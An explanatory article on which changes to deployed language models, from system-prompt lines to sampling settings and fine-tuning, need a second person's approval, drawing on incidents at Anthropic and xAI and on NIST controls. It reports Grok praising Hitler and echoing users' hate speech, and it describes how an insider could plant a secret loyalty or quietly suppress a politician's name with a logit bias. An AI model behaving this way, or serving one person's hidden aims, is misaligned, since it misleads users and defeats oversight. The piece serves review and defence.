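# Materiality thresholds for multi-party approval of changes to AI models

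## What can be changed in a deployed model, and why some changes need a second person

A materiality threshold separates the changes to an AI model that one employee may make alone from those that need independent approval before they take effect. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, alter them many times between announced releases. For example, an engineer may reword an instruction, a product team may lower a default setting to save computing time, or a safety team may tighten a filter. Most of these edits are routine, and sending all of them to a committee would slow improvements to the product, but a few can change what millions of people read.

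Changes above the materiality threshold require multi-party approval, meaning that at least one person other than the author must approve a change before it takes effect. Software companies have long had such rules for code. Language models add a difficulty, because editing one line or one number can alter a model's answers on many subjects, and nobody can tell from the edit alone how the answers will change.

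### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training produces. For any text, the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The operator, the company that runs the service, can intervene at almost every step. It can put text in front of the user's message, adjust the scores, change how the software draws tokens, send the request to another model or block the finished answer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of an AI system that includes prompts and retrieval databases as well as weights, because these strongly influence what the system can do.

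Who can change each part, and how quickly, varies between firms. Where a developer sells access to its model, the customers often set the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools themselves. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Part | What it does | Who typically changes it | How fast a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Training teams at the developer | Days or weeks of training and tests, then hours or days of rollout |
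| System prompt | Gives standing instructions, which the operator places before every conversation | Product engineers | Minutes if a server supplies it; the next release if it ships inside an app |
| Sampling settings | Govern the draw of each token. The main one is temperature, the number by which software divides the logits before sampling; higher values make unlikely tokens more likely | Product or infrastructure engineers | Minutes |
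| Logit biases | Add a number to the logit of a chosen token to make it more or less likely | Product or infrastructure engineers | Minutes |
| Reasoning effort | Sets how much a model thinks before it answers | Product teams set the default; users can often override it | Minutes, or the next release |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Infrastructure engineers | Minutes |
| Filters | Inspect inputs and outputs and block some of them | Safety teams | Minutes for a new cut-off score, days or weeks for a retrained filter |
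| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or call other software | Product engineers, and outside firms that run the tools | Minutes, sometimes without any act by the operator |
| Retrieved documents | Supply text that a search step pastes into the model's input | Anyone who can edit the database or web page | The next search or re-indexing |

Changes outside a model's weights can damage a product. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but the code cleared it again at every later turn. On 16 April, it added a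 line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. These problems lasted 34, 15 and 4 days respectively, and did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced at first.

Engineers can partly choose how fast a change takes effect. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes practice at Google and advises engineers to keep configuration files under version control, have colleagues review each edit, and send a new file to a few servers first, checking their health before gradually widening the rollout. Such a check will detect a crashed server, but it will miss a model that replies promptly and fluently while leaving out one person's name.

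### What a second person is for

Multi-party approval catches honest mistakes, and it stops one insider from changing a widely used model to serve private or political ends. *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), gives a scenario for each danger. In one, an engineer tries to shut down a service in a group of machines that carries no user traffic, but mistypes the group's name or uses the wrong terminal window and shuts down a live service instead. In the other, a malicious engineer disrupts the service. If a colleague had to confirm the command, they would have a chance to stop it in either case.

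A second reviewer can catch mistakes. Review also protects against bad actors, and much of that protection comes before anyone reads the change. Barrett and colleagues explain that an employee who must show a change to a colleague risks discipline, while an attacker with a stolen account has to compromise a second person or disguise the change well enough to pass review. If the system also keeps a permanent, tamper-resistant record, investigators can later find out who approved what.

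Reviewers don't always stop a bad change, though. An engineer may not dare to refuse a request from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk, and Barrett and colleagues warn that an approval system has little value unless people are able to say no. Reviewers who are willing to refuse can also miss faults. Anthropic says the faulty Claude Code change of 26 March passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

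Two-person rules at AI developers have often concerned access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over all systems that developers use to build, train, host and deploy the most capable models. Under that design, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic later listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls in ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Those controls mainly address theft by outsiders. Someone given access under such a rule may still be able to make an edit that no colleague reads.

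Requiring approval of the change itself closes that gap. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which Google last updated in May 2024, describes an automatic check on software that runs on Borg, Google's system for managing jobs across its data centres. Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. By default, configuration goes through the same process, so nobody can alter a parameter or a command-line flag without review. The check limits what one employee can do alone, whether that employee means harm, has lost control of an account or was given access by accident. Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. It relies there on alternative controls that it does not name.

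*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while advancing one person's interests, and that such models could later spread into governments and armies. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat, because they may hold or demand the permissions to do this, and concludes that safeguards must withstand even the most senior insiders. It proposes that developers divide the work among teams, so that the people who write the specification of a model's behaviour do not also write the training code and run the training. It recommends that several people review all code used in development and that strict access controls protect both the process and the weights. It also recommends that developers take a digital fingerprint of the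 weights right after training, store it in several safe places and regularly check that it still matches. Forethought concedes that two people could conspire to write and approve bad code, and that many of these measures could lower productivity or create legal risk.

That argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. Forethought judged that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025, because the training takes a lot of technical work. A cruder bias needs no training. One person can write it into a system prompt in minutes, as unauthorized edits to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, showed in 2025. Such an edit doesn't change the weights, so comparing their fingerprints before and after won't detect it.

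Developers are also building ways to detect tampering. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that one such project is a response to the possibility that very sophisticated attackers might modify models after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including both staff and AI models. Such records help a company find a bad change after someone has made it, whereas prior approval is meant to keep the change from reaching users.

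### The two errors of a threshold

A company could require approval for everything and so need no threshold, but Barrett and colleagues point out that controls on people's access take engineering time and can reduce productivity. They advise companies to sort data and actions by risk instead of protecting everything to the same degree. Google sorts services by the data they can access. Services with access to user data or other sensitive information must meet the full policy, and others may run under a looser one. This approach suits a rule meant to protect data, but it does not separate the changes that matter to a model's answers from those that do not.

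A lower threshold for reviewing model changes lets fewer harmful changes through unreviewed, but it also delays more harmless ones. Suppose a given type of change is harmful with probability p, a harmful change does damage H, and a reviewer stops a harmful change with probability r. Review then prevents an expected loss of p × r × H per change, and is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. To use invented figures, if one change in a thousand is harmful, reviewers stop half of the harmful ones, and each would do $1 million of damage, review is worth up to $500 per change.

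Real figures are hard to find, and they can change with the threshold. For deliberate abuse, p depends on the rule, because a person who wants to escape review will look for a change that falls below the threshold. The value of r may drop if reviewers face a long queue of harmless edits and begin to approve them unread. A threshold that is too low can therefore also lead reviewers to approve harmful changes.

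In United States securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. That test assumes one kind of reader with one kind of decision to make. People ask a language model about tax, illness, code and elections, so a change that means nothing to most of them may matter a great deal to a few. Users also seldom learn that a setting has changed, and they cannot tell from a handful of answers whether the model left out a name by policy or by chance. Even a reasonable user's sense of what is important is a poor guide to a change's effects, since few people would have guessed that a limit on reply length could make a model's code worse. A test for models therefore has to depend on which component a change touches, how far it moves measured behaviour, or both, because a company can check these before release.

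### Five sample changes

Five changes, labelled A to E, give any such test something to sort.

- **A: temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0.** Unlikely tokens become more likely in every answer, on every subject. An engineer might do this to get more varied prose.
- **B: a logit bias of −5 on the name of one politician.** The name becomes much less likely wherever the model might have produced it, and most other answers stay as they were. There could be an innocent reason, such as a clumsy response to a legal complaint, but the same edit would serve a partisan.
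- **C: one system-prompt line that caps reply length.** The Claude Code line of April 2026 is a real counterpart. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. Only after the complaints did the company remove prompt lines one at a time and run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two of its models.
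- **D: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium.** Anthropic made this change too, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It told users the reason and let them switch back, yet most stayed on the new default.
- **E: newly fine-tuned weights.** Fine-tuning is further training on selected data. It can alter any behaviour of the model, and a reviewer who compares old weights with new sees only columns of numbers. Forethought notes that such an update to a widely deployed system could remove its guardrails or introduce a secret loyalty, and also that technical staff fine-tune models frequently in ordinary research.

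The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. B changes a single number, yet it has the most obvious political use of these changes. A reviewer can read C in a few seconds and still fail to foresee its effects, as the staff who tested it did.

After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic announced that it would run a broad suite of tests on every change to the product's system prompt. For any change that could trade off against intelligence, it promised more tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of observation before wider release. The first promise covers C because C edits the system prompt, regardless of the effect anyone expects. The second covers D, which the company had already measured as reducing intelligence, but it applies only when someone suspects such a loss. Anthropic wrote both promises with the quality of its coding product in mind. As worded, neither would cover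 B, because a logit bias is not part of the system prompt and a model that omits one politician's name can be as intelligent as before.

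## How far a small setting can move a model's behaviour

A company that wanted a light review process might exempt temperature, logit biases and small wording edits, since engineers adjust them often and can undo them in minutes. Sample changes A, B and C would then all escape approval. We can calculate exactly how temperature and logit biases affect a single token, but we can't do this for wording edits, where the evidence comes from experiments and from faults in released products.

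### The sampling formula

If zᵢ is the logit of token i, bᵢ its bias and T the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + bᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + bⱼ)/T)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher T shrinks those gaps. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

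Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, whose logits differ by 8. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increases the less likely token's probability from about 0.001% to about 0.034%, a factor of roughly 31. The proportional increase is larger for rarer tokens. The same temperature change multiplies the less likely token's probability by about 5.5 when the logits differ by 4, and by about 170 when they differ by 12.

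This matters because safety training usually makes harmful continuations unlikely without making them impossible. If a million conversations each reached one such point, the unlikely token would appear about 11 times at T = 0.7 and about 335 times at T = 1.0. Someone who tried 1,000 of those conversations at T = 1.0 would still have a 70% chance of never seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a model that gives safe answers throughout a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities. They report that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

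A bias works differently, since it singles out one token. At T = 1, a bias of −5 multiplies the odds of that token by exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The effect on its probability depends on how sure the model was to begin with:

| Probability before the bias | Probability after a bias of −5 at T = 1 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 87% |
| 99% | 40% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.07% |

Sample change B can therefore act as censorship and still pass a casual check. If a user asks who holds a certain office, a model that would have given the politician's name with 99.9% probability before the change will usually still give it. But when the user asks for promising candidates or a summary of a debate, the model can use other names, so this one almost never appears, and there is no false statement to reveal the omission. A larger negative bias would remove the name from the direct answer as well.

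Changing the temperature also changes the strength of every bias already in place. At T = 0.7, the same bias would cut a token's probability from 50% to 0.08%, about an eighth of what remains at T = 1.

### What a calculation on one token leaves out

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and an answer may take hundreds of draws. If each of 500 draws carried the risk in the two-token example, the chance of at least one unlikely token would be about 0.5% at T = 0.7 and 15% at T = 1.0. Most such tokens do no harm. But the model scores each token based on the ones before it, so one odd word can lead the rest of the answer astray, though the model can also recover.

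Many services also exclude the least likely tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values. With a threshold of 0.999, the temperature change in the first example would have no effect, because the more likely token has a probability above 99.9% at both temperatures and would always be chosen. If the gap were 6 instead of 8, and the software applied the temperature before the cut-off, the less likely token would be excluded at T = 0.7 but have a 0.25% chance of being drawn at T = 1.0. Reviewers therefore need to know the cut-off to judge a change of temperature.

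A bias against a surname can affect other words, because surnames often consist of several tokens and the same tokens can appear elsewhere. If a senator's name began with the token "Green", a bias against that token would also suppress mentions of the colour and the party. The model may even avoid the bias by writing "the senator" instead of the name. The formula therefore gives the exact effect of a bias on one draw, but not its effect on a whole answer.

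### Experiments on temperature

The closest experiment to sample change A, in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights each. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the labels for the five answers differed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

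Most of that rise happens below T = 0.7, where sample change A starts. Average disagreement across the four models was already 16.8% at that temperature. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, disagreement rose from 17.2% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed for Qwen3 8B. Some of the disagreement also came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to a few sets of identical answers.

Full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%, even though refusals were less stable. Larsen suggests this may be because high temperatures produce less coherent answers that fail to engage with the request. A company that compared average compliance before and after change A could therefore record an improvement even as responses to individual requests became less predictable. Users can exploit that unpredictability by asking again. Among the 454 pairs of request and model that yielded full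 compliance at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two.

In other research, temperature made almost no difference to a model's marking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to 1,151 physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, with five runs at each of the higher two. When the model marked without a reference solution, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 on a scale where 1 is the full mark. When the researchers supplied a false solution, its average error nearly doubled, to between 0.358 and 0.369 across the same temperatures.

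*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports a similar null result for commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers tested whether such models ask for missing information when a problem is incomplete. They compared one answer at temperature 0 with five at temperature 0.6, on 50 problems from each category in each data source, and found only slight differences.

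Training partly explains why results differ. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem from a small Qwen model, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Before this training, higher temperatures lowered accuracy on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. After it, the effect largely disappeared. The same change in temperature can therefore matter for one set of weights but not for the next. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in other models, but it does mean that a company should repeat its temperature tests after sample change E.

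The effect of temperature also depends on how hard the question is. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which a model's chance of success is at least half of its best. It reports that the best temperature shifts with difficulty, and that harder questions have fewer efficient temperatures in common. A temperature that looks harmless on an easy test may therefore reduce a model's success on a hard one.

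### Experiments on wording

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that prompt formatting, such as spacing or the layout of options, could shift scores on standard tests considerably. Later work has disputed how much of this shift the models themselves cause.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded templates. Under conventional scoring, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the listed answers, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model read Gemma-2's answers and judged whether they were right. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form.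 This is reassuring if a person reads the answer, but less so for a customer whose software expects a single letter and gets a sentence.

Individual answers can also change while the average score stays steady. Human annotators checked the answers to a sample of the questions, and for 27% of them the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

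Newer models are not immune. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged, and measured the largest loss of accuracy within each kind of alteration, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
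| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These percentages are worst cases, and chance variation inflates them somewhat because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. A stray newline or quotation mark lowered the smaller Llama's score by over 20 points, while rewriting a sentence did not lower it, even though the stray character looks more trivial to a reviewer. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, making them easier.

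Other tests of paraphrase disagree about its average effect. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although their ranking barely changed. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that averaging over many paraphrases can hide large shifts caused by particular kinds of paraphrase. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies whom or what models choose to protect. One question asks which the model would deal with first if rain were falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded questions and four models, the study found no statistically reliable shift towards or away from the dog and its counterparts in other questions. It adds that this does not show that arbitrary rewording is harmless.

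All these experiments were meant to keep the meaning the same, and most changed the user's question. An edit to a system prompt usually adds or removes an instruction, as sample change C does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme example, using versions of GPT-4.1 deliberately fine-tuned on data built around a Hitler persona. With no system prompt, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. With the line "When roleplaying, be funny!" they did so in 69%, and with a line asking for an unexpected character, they never did. On a broader set of questions, the share of harmful or hostile answers varied between 3% and 19% across prompts, with no clear pattern. No company would knowingly deploy these models, so the percentages do not carry over to products, but they show that a cheerful line about style can bring out behaviour already present in the weights. The reply-length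 limit in Claude Code had a milder unexpected effect of the same sort.

### A sampling fault at Anthropic

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its code for picking tokens on TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Different steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so they did not always rank the same token highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, the company rewrote part of the code to fix the fault, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed the rewrite had dealt with the cause.

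It had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The top token could again disappear. In the two-token example, that would raise the other token's probability from 0.034% to 100%, a far larger change than any ordinary adjustment of temperature could cause. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected some traffic to two other models. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

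Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which was slightly less efficient. It noted that even this fix could slightly change which tokens are kept near the top-p threshold, so a few customers might want to retune top-p.

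Two other faults ran at the same time. A misconfiguration on 25 August acted as an accidental logit bias. It gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, and some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The other fault, which began on 5 August, at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After engineers made a routine adjustment to load balancing on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Nobody involved had meant to change what the models wrote.

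### Grok's prompt in July 2025

Like a bias, a system prompt can single out one subject, and it can do so in plain English. In early July 2025, after the unauthorized edits of February and May, xAI changed the system prompt for the version of Grok that answers questions on the social network X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI used the new prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

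Complaints and single examples prove little, because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. WBUR (2025) reports one such example, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates. The New York Times tested Grok more systematically. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's API, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics, but under the 6 July prompt it replied that the left had been associated with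 more violent incidents.

By the time of the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. The Decoder writes that Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination, while heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues had moved further left. Averaging all the answers would have partly cancelled out these shifts. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the same instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

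Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate the prompt's effect, as long as every prompt runs on the same model. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so comparing public answers from before and after that date would mix the effect of the prompt with that of the new weights. However, the replay used only 41 questions, and an API call leaves out the surrounding thread on X, which mattered a good deal.

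On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to other code, late on 7 July, which brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, rather than the lines about media bias. xAI tested the effect of removing instructions and identified three as responsible. In them, it had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, the last two led Grok to match the hostility of users who were already posting hate speech. Only xAI has published such an analysis, and it had reasons to prefer a technical cause. But if it is right, two of the three lines were advice on tone that a reviewer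 would readily approve.

A week later xAI edited the prompt again. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's explanation. Grok 4 had searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" jokes, and it had searched for what xAI or Musk thought when asked for its opinion.

Outsiders can detect edits to a system prompt without seeing it. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) repeatedly asked models the same general questions under two system prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the averages. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a gap. The test correctly classified all 50 pairs of variants of Grok 4's real prompt, 37 with an ideological edit and 13 without. It also worked almost perfectly when the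 edited prompt gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and instructed it not to reveal that belief, even though the questions were unrelated to the theory. However, a positive result shows only that the answers differ, and with enough samples the test would flag harmless edits too, so it cannot determine by itself whether a change is material.

### Which settings have a safe range

For a defined task and a given set of weights, a company can measure average performance at several temperatures and exempt moves between those that gave the same result. In the physics marking, temperatures from 0 to 0.8 did so. Sample change A ends outside that range, at a temperature where refusals by Llama 3.1 8B were markedly less stable. The exemption should lapse when the weights or the top-p threshold change. Average performance is also a poor guide to rare outputs. Without a cut-off, a step from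 0.7 to 0.75 doubles the odds of a token whose logit is 8 below that of the most likely token.

A logit bias of size b on one token can change any token's probability in a single draw by at most the hyperbolic tangent of b/(4T), where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the limit is 2.5 percentage points for a bias of 0.1 and 85 points for a bias of 5. A company could safely exempt biases of 0.1 on isolated tokens from approval, but hardly anyone would want to set one. A bias large enough to be useful can also suppress a name, and whether it matters depends on the token, so it cannot be determined from the bias's size alone.

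Engineers expect a rewrite of the sampling code to leave the outputs unchanged. They can check this by feeding the same inputs to the old and new versions and comparing the probabilities. To catch the Anthropic fault, which came and went with batch size, they would have had to run that check under the conditions of live traffic.

Wording has no scale on which to set a permitted range. The number of words changed is a poor substitute, because a four-word edit more than doubled the rate of one harmful response, and stray characters did more damage to a small model than whole new sentences did. A company that tests one edit and finds no change in the behaviour it measured cannot promise that the next edit of equal length will also make no difference.

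## Lists of components that always need approval

The company lists the components that need approval whenever anyone changes them, whatever the size or purpose of the edit. Each component on the list is called a covered surface. If the system prompt is one, a second person must approve a corrected comma as well as a new political instruction. With a list, nobody has to judge how much an edit will change the model's answers, which nobody can tell from the edit's length.

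### How a company builds the list

Compiling the list starts with an inventory of everything that can affect a model's answers, including components beyond the weights, prompts and filters. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 arose in sampling code, a server configuration and load balancing, which few people would think of as parts of a model. Engineers can find such components by following a request through the system and recording every file, database and service that any machine reads between the question and the reply. They should look for text that other code adds to the prompt at the last moment, the tool descriptions given to the model, and the backup model that answers when the main one is overloaded.

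The company then chooses its covered surfaces and ties each to a place where software can block a change. For example, it lists a named file in a repository, because "the system prompt" is too vague to enforce. The repository blocks a new version of the file until someone other than the author approves it, and the live servers load only the approved version. Both steps are necessary, because an engineer who can also type a new prompt into an administration page can bypass the repository's rule.

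Each approval should apply to one exact version. Otherwise, an author could get approval for harmless text and change it before release. Software can prevent this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved file and rejecting any file with a different one. Changes to the list itself and to the code that enforces it must also require approval, because an engineer who could remove logit biases from the list without approval could then add a logit bias to the model without approval.

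The system logs every change, including those that need no approval, and records its author, any approver, the time, and the old and new values. If answers go wrong after a change that needed no approval, investigators can use the log to find the cause, and the company can add the changed component to the list.

### Three ways to write the rule

A company can list what needs approval and exempt everything else, or list what is exempt and require approval for everything else. For numerical settings, it can also approve a range in advance and let one person change the setting within that range.

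| Form of the rule | Example | What happens to a new component that nobody has classified | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered list | Weights, system prompts and filters need approval | One person may change it | Harmful changes to missing components escape review |
| Exemption list | Everything needs approval except the text of buttons and menus | It needs approval | Harmless changes wait until someone adds an exemption |
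| Pre-approved range | Temperature may move between 0.6 and 0.9 | Depends on the list that the range belongs to | Nobody tested some of the permitted values |

AI products often gain new components, which favours the exemption list. Its mistakes are also easier to notice, because engineers complain when a harmless edit has to wait, whereas a gap in a covered list may stay hidden until somebody uses it. But these complaints tend to lengthen the exemption list, since hardly anyone will ask to remove an exemption. A broad exemption can also remove the approval requirement for the changes whose effects are hardest to foresee. Google's exception for machine-learning code under development may do this, depending on its alternative controls.

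Approving a range means approving every value in it. In the earlier two-token example, where the logits differ by 8, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the unlikely token's probability by about 85. The rule allows this change but blocks sample change A, from 0.7 to 1.0, which multiplies the probability by only about 31. This makes some sense because the allowed change leaves the token at about 0.014%, while A leaves it at 0.034%. A range limits a setting's final value but not the size of a single change, so the company should test both ends of the range before approving it.

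Testing one setting at a time is not enough. Suppose the company also lets the top-p threshold move between 0.99 and 0.999, and the service starts with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.99. If two tokens have logits that differ by 6, the software never draws the less likely one. This remains true if an engineer raises only the temperature to 0.9 or only top-p to 0.999. If the engineer makes both changes, the token appears in about 0.13% of draws. With n settings there are 2ⁿ combinations of extremes, so four settings require 16 tests. Even those may miss a problem in the middle of a range.

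### The NIST controls

General security standards already contain most of this design. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of protective measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. A stricter version, CM-3(1), uses software to notify the approvers and block the change until they approve it. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse a change's effects on security and privacy before making it, and an addition to CM-4 recommends looking for flaws and "intentional malice" in a separate test environment.

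CM-5 restricts who can make changes. An optional part, CM-5(4), adds dual authorization, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change to selected components. They check that the change correctly implements what the organisation approved. A company that used both controls would separate the decision to change a prompt from the check that the right text has gone into the live system. NIST suggests rotating the people who do this to make collusion harder.

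CM-6 has a rough counterpart to a pre-approved range. It requires the organisation to set and document values for its configuration settings, then identify, document and approve any deviations from them for the components it selects.

None of these controls determines which parts of an AI model need approval. A company could follow CM-3 fully and still leave its system prompt off the list. It could also leave out the strictest measures. NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. *CM-3*, a page on the reference site CSF Tools, places automatic blocking only in the high baseline, and Open Security Architecture, another reference site, shows no baseline for dual authorization. In the impact analysis, an analyst who looked only at security and privacy might find nothing wrong with sample change B, because it leaks no data and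 opens no system to attack.

NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI in documents it calls overlays. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that, for example, forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. NIST warns in the outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias, and the overlay would extend the impact analysis to cover behaviour. An analyst following that guidance would have a reason to examine change B.

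However, the outline does not mention prompts or sampling settings. It includes "model configuration artifacts" in the baseline configuration but does not specify what they are. NIST proposes adding CM-3, CM-5 and CM-6 to the overlay, but not automatic blocking or dual authorization. The moderate baseline, which NIST assumes organisations have adopted, does not require either of these measures. NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete.

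A separate volume will cover generative AI, including large language models. NIST planned to release a draft of the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, but in October the January outline was still the latest overlay text on the project's page. That page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, took its present name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The page gives model weights and configuration settings as examples of components the overlays will address, but it doesn't mention prompts.

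### The Grok edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user posted screenshots of an instruction in the model's system prompt. According to VentureBeat, the instruction told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk was then working for President Trump's administration, so the instruction protected both xAI's owner and his political ally.

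Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed the edit and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin wrote that the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved and that the company had reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

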